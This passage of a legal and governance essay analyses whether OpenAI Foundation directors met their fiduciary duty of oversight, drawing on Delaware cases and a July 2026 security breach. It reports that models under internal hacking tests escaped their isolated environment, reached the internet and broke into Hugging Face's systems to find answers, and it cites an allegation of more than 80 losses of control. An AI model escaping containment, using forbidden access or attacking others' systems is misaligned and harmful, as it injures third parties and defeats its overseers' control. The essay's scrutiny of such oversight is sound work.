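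Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, disputed that OpenAI needed so much money. She agreed that its commercial products required the computing power it got through Microsoft, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra. Her view fits the mission's wording, but a court would probably defer to directors who feared that OpenAI would lose its influence if it fell far behind.

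### Questions about two seats

Altman's testimony on Helion covered his outside investments but not how he separates his duties to the Foundation from his duties to the company. No director on both boards is known to have testified about how he decides which board he is acting for, or when he would leave a Foundation meeting because of his company seat. Not For Private Gain, which used the trial transcript for its September review, was still asking OpenAI to disclose this information.

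The lawyers had little reason to ask about the directors' two sets of duties, which began to differ only in October 2025, more than a year after Musk sued. His claims depended on what the founders had promised him and when he learned that they had changed course. OpenAI had no need to raise a subject that might embarrass Taylor, and Musk's side could gain more from evidence that Altman was dishonest or had grown rich. Bonta and Jennings can ask members of the safety committee and senior company executives about the duties at their regular meetings, but the public does not hear the answers.

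## The duty to oversee and the security breach of July 2026

At Musk's trial in May 2026, Zico Kolter described how the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's models. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken into another company's systems. Directors can breach their duties by failing to oversee an organization, even if they never voted for anything that went wrong. Delaware courts set a high standard for finding this kind of breach, and the public evidence about the July incident does not meet it. But OpenAI's staff had warnings for nearly eight weeks, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone passed them on to the committee.

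### What Delaware directors must watch for

The modern rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders argued that the directors should have caught this. William Allen, the Delaware judge, wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable. He thought Caremark's directors had probably done enough, and he called a failure-of-oversight claim possibly the hardest kind in corporate law to win.

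The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors are liable if they never tried to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously neglected to monitor it. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a reasonable system, even though that system had failed. The court also treated such a failure of oversight as disloyalty, so a clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness does not cover it.

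Stockholders did better in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell, a Texas company. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had heard about them. The board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule about what managers had to report. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell's managers had dealt with government inspectors, but the court held that the directors needed their own system for monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

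Directors can meet their duty to oversee even with a weak oversight system. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into customers' networks. According to the stockholders, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. But it had made two committees responsible for the subject, and the judge found poor reporting rather than bad faith. It also mattered to him that the directors had not let the company break the law. Delaware courts are more reluctant to blame directors for missing a business risk than for tolerating illegal conduct.

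### The same duty at a charity

All four cases concerned businesses, but a charity's directors probably owe at least as much, since corporate principles generally apply to them under *Oberly*. Judge Gesell also faulted Sibley's trustees for a similar failure of oversight without requiring proof of bad faith. An attorney general who wanted a court to order better oversight, rather than make directors pay damages, might therefore be able to rely on the duty of care.

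Both of OpenAI's boards have an oversight role. The company's board should hear about problems first. The Foundation's board has to make sure that it learns of serious risks to the mission, and then decide whether to use its powers. Directors who sit on both boards will find it harder to plead ignorance. If they learn at a company meeting that a model has escaped its controls, they can hardly claim not to have known it as Foundation directors.

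A Foundation director also has to consider more risks than a company director does. Suppose a model escapes a test environment and operates on the internet for a day without doing any damage. The company has lost nothing and perhaps broken no law, so its directors might reasonably leave the matter to the engineers. But the Foundation exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and a failure to contain a model is evidence that it might not. Safety is at least as central to the Foundation as food safety was to Blue Bell, the ice cream maker.

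### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, the first of them within 90 days (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Paul Nakasone joined in June and Kolter later that summer. At that stage the committee could only advise, and Altman, as chief executive, was helping to judge the safety of his own company's work.

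The board made the committee an oversight committee that September and gave it the power to delay launches, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Kolter took over as chair, and Altman and Taylor left. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, when he joined the Foundation's board. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve, three of the five members are dual directors.

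The overlap between the boards does less harm in safety decisions than in others, because the safety exception makes the mission the only consideration on both boards. Directors' outside interests can still conflict with the mission. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, D'Angelo also owned equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. He could lose money if safety measures reduced OpenAI's need for computing power.

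Paragraph 11 of the California Attorney General's agreement lets the committee halt a release or require other "mitigation measures" even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its members can therefore disagree with the thresholds themselves as well as with how staff applied them. The Foundation must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to this authority.

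The committee's approval right comes from an unpublished contract. Paragraph 9 requires the contract to be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the recapitalization. OpenAI had to send the contract to Bonta's office. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain observed that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the right, including whether it was still in place.

If "current practice" was for the committee to approve only releases, the contract may not let it block a training run or a dangerous internal test. The committee's oversight role is wider, since paragraph 9 mentions the development of models as well as their deployment. A power to require "mitigation measures" could also include stopping a test. But without a right of approval, the committee depends on somebody telling it what is going on, and it may have had no such right over the model mainly responsible for the July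 breach, which was never meant for release.

### Two formal delays

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model. It had held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that he had not explained when or why the committee acted.

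The testimony is good evidence that the committee does some work. Its members received information about models before release, sometimes found it inadequate, and got more. Sibley's investment committee, by contrast, never met. The absence of pushback is harder to interpret, because it could mean that managers respect the committee or that its requests barely inconvenienced them. What Kolter said is consistent with a delay of either two days or two months.

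His examples also all concerned models intended for public release. He testified on 12 May, the date OpenAI later gave for the first unauthorized message in the events that led to the breach.

### Eight weeks of warnings

During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) and Not For Private Gain.

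| Date in 2026 | Event | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A model uses an unauthorized channel and gains forbidden internet access | An internal team |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them is not required | Incident responders |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails | The security team and those leading the response |
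| 7 July | The tests resume | The same people, presumably |
| 11 to 13 July | The models break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it was attacked | The public |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the activity, which it then connects to Hugging Face | OpenAI's security staff |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role | The committee, by this date at the latest |

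OpenAI wrote that the significance of the late May warning was "not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July incident. It conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and that weaknesses in how staff escalated them contributed to the breach. If the warning never reached the people in charge of security, it probably never reached a committee of part-time directors either.

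OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. The version it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. A safety committee might be expected to ask about this sort of gap in OpenAI's safeguards.

### What the committee heard

OpenAI has not disclosed anything it told the committee before 21 July. In its announcement that day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls and their impact, and that the controls were slowing down research. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July, OpenAI promised to go over the results with the committee and the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal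 staff body.

These statements describe a committee that was informed after the fact. The account of 26 August does not mention the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it read the findings before publication, asked for changes or drew its own conclusions.

The committee was also an awkward choice to oversee the review, because one obvious subject was why warnings had not been passed up the organization, and they should have ended up with the committee. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated why the models behaved as they did, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped check what the models had done. None of the three is known to have examined the directors. No known inquiry since the breach has examined the directors' oversight in a way comparable to WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal.

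### Part-time directors without a staff

Not For Private Gain mainly objects that the committee lacks the means to do its job. The committee's members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation works full-time on overseeing the company. The Foundation's first full-time hires were for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September. At trial, Bret Taylor described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization, which fits this hiring.

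Paragraph 13 gives the Foundation an easy remedy by entitling it to free staff and technology from the company. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this paragraph. But the company has to provide only what the Foundation reasonably needs, and nobody has reported that the company has refused a request. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the agreement as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but paragraph 13 does not say that. If the committee has no staff because it never asked for any, the company may have complied fully, and the Foundation's directors would be at fault.

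Borrowed staff would not be ideal anyway, since they would be checking their own employer's work. The Foundation could afford to hire its own. Ten experts at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or half a percent of the $1 billion it planned to spend on grants. They could read incident reports, talk to engineers and tell the committee which of a hundred alerts deserved its attention, which Kolter cannot do himself because he has a university department to run.

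Critics have also pointed to signs that the committee should have noticed even without a staff. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe enough. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but in September 2026 the published version was still the one from April 2025. A director could have spotted the problem by reading that version, which did not reflect that the committee now belonged to the nonprofit and left safeguards for the most dangerous models to a later update. OpenAI classed its next model, Astra, as having critical hacking ability before it had made that update.

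It is less clear whether OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team. *OpenAI Report Card* states that it did so just before the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traces this claim to a Financial Times report that the team was disbanded in July, and adds that OpenAI says the team still exists.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have occurred. It paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to safety and security, and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring of every test and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also tightened its rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

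These are substantial changes, and the 30-minute rule especially would have been useful in June. But they mostly concern engineers. The published escalation rules do not require staff to inform the committee at any point. A board that had learned from Blue Bell would want such a requirement, for example a rule that staff tell the chair within a day about any model that gets out of its test environment.

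In November OpenAI began letting outsiders check more of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Even so, independent assessors could give the committee information that does not come from management, which it has lacked. It is not known whether they will report to the committee directly.

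Christiano's appointment strengthens the committee more directly than any other change. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions, and he once led alignment research at OpenAI, so he knows what to ask. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the risks. He also thought the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and there is still almost no evidence of that kind on which to judge the committee.

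### Meetings, a subpoena and a lawsuit

Paragraph 18 requires OpenAI to help set the agenda for its regular meetings with Bonta's office and to provide timely information about its operations. Of the Foundation's directors, only the members of its Mission & Strategy Committee must be available, though Bonta's office could presumably ask to see the Safety and Security Committee too. Nothing about the timing or content of the meetings is public.

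They evidently did not give Bonta the information he wanted about the breach. He opened an investigation in September and had served an investigative subpoena by 2 October, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Fifteen states have made their own demands, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states contend that the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight.

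On 16 November Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued both the Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and then refused to provide details, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If that is true, it is hard to reconcile with the promise of timely information in paragraph 18.

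OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed or faced reports of similar incidents, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious. Pusateri's point is a fair defense of the engineers, but it helps the directors less, because they should have been asking about a risk that the whole industry knows about.

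The suit alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance. It does not accuse any director of breaching a fiduciary duty. But Bonta named the Foundation as a defendant, so the charity could have to pay for something that happened inside the company.

### The missing mission report

Not For Private Gain expected the company's first annual report on the mission, which paragraph 17 requires, soon after the recapitalization's anniversary in late October 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's home page did not mention one at the start of October, and none is known to have appeared by early December. OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of 2026, since the paragraph sets no date, but that would be a strained reading because the promise is already more than thirteen months old.

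There is therefore no official account of how the committee dealt with the breach. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain what it told the committee about earlier incidents, what the committee did in response, and whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asked for figures on the money and staff the committee receives, so outsiders could compare them from year to year. Those would be useful, but the company writes the report and has an interest in making its overseers look well informed. No agreement prevents the Foundation from publishing a separate account by the committee.

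### Would a court find a breach?

Based on public information, the directors probably did not breach their duty to oversee. Blue Bell's directors had no system for hearing about food safety, whereas the Foundation has a safety committee that has delayed models and is chaired by an expert who may attend every meeting of the company's board. A challenger would reply that this system covered releases but missed internal testing, where models ran with fewer safeguards. That is a serious criticism of how the directors designed their oversight, but the SolarWinds directors escaped liability even though their reporting system was also poor.

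The warnings from May to July would count against the directors only if they knew about them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. A director who ignores a warning she has received may be acting in bad faith, but one who never received it usually is not. The best evidence of what the directors knew would be the committee's minutes for those weeks, which Bonta may be able to obtain. The stockholders in *Marchand* relied on what their company's minutes left out.

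A challenger would also want to show that the company broke the law. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the models to attack Hugging Face, so an ordinary hacking charge looks unlikely. California's AI safety statute, SB 53, fines developers who break their own published safety framework, but the framework OpenAI wrote for SB 53 mostly covers models it has deployed externally. If Bonta wins his suit, stockholders could cite the judgment against the directors. The 2% minimum for enforcing the balancing duty probably would not stop them, because an oversight claim enforces a different duty.

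The directors' position has been weaker since 21 July, because they can no longer say they did not know. In October they received another warning, from three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the committee among others, that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. They denied leaking to the press. The committee does not have to accept their version, but it would be unwise not to investigate, because it depends on employees being willing to report bad news. If a similar breach happened in 2027 and the minutes showed that nobody had followed up on the letter or checked whether the new alert rules worked, a claim under *Stone* would be much stronger.

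An attorney general doesn't have to wait for that. He could argue now that the duty of care requires better oversight of internal testing, and ask for an order like the one Gesell made at Sibley. The order might require a written rule on which incidents staff must report to the committee and how quickly, and a list of those incidents before each meeting.
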